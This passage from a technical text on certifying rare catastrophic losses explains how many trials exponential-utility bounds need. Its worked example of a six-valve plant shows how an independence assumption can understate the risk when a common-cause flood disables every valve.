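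The adversary also shows why a large β is hard to use with estimated probabilities. Suppose the operator has tried an action $N$ times without reaching a state from which the remaining cost is $v$. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability of reaching that state is below about $3/N$. The certificate has to allow for a probability that high, which can increase the expected exponential by as much as $(3/N)\,e^{\beta v}$. This increase falls below 1 only when $N$ exceeds $3e^{\beta v}$.

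As shown earlier, a tight certificate for a single loss of probability $p$ at the catastrophic level $c$ needs β of at least about $\log(1/p)/c$. If $v = c$, then $e^{\beta v}$ is $1/p$, and certifying a probability near one in a million takes at least about 3 million trials. If the unseen state could cost $3c$, the minimum rises to about $3 \times 10^{18}$ trials. If a single step causes the loss, capping that step's cost at $c$ brings the minimum back to about 3 million.

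Counting whole trajectories would also take about 3 million runs without a catastrophe, so the model saves data only if it connects the rare event to more frequent ones. The earlier plant has six valves in a row and suffers its loss once in a million runs. If each valve fails in 100 out of 1,000 separate tests, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that all six failure probabilities are below about 0.125. Multiplying these six bounds limits the probability of the loss to about four in a million after only 6,000 tests. This limit depends on the valves failing independently, which separate tests cannot confirm. If a flood that disables all six has a probability of one in 10,000, the true probability of the loss is at least 25 times the limit.
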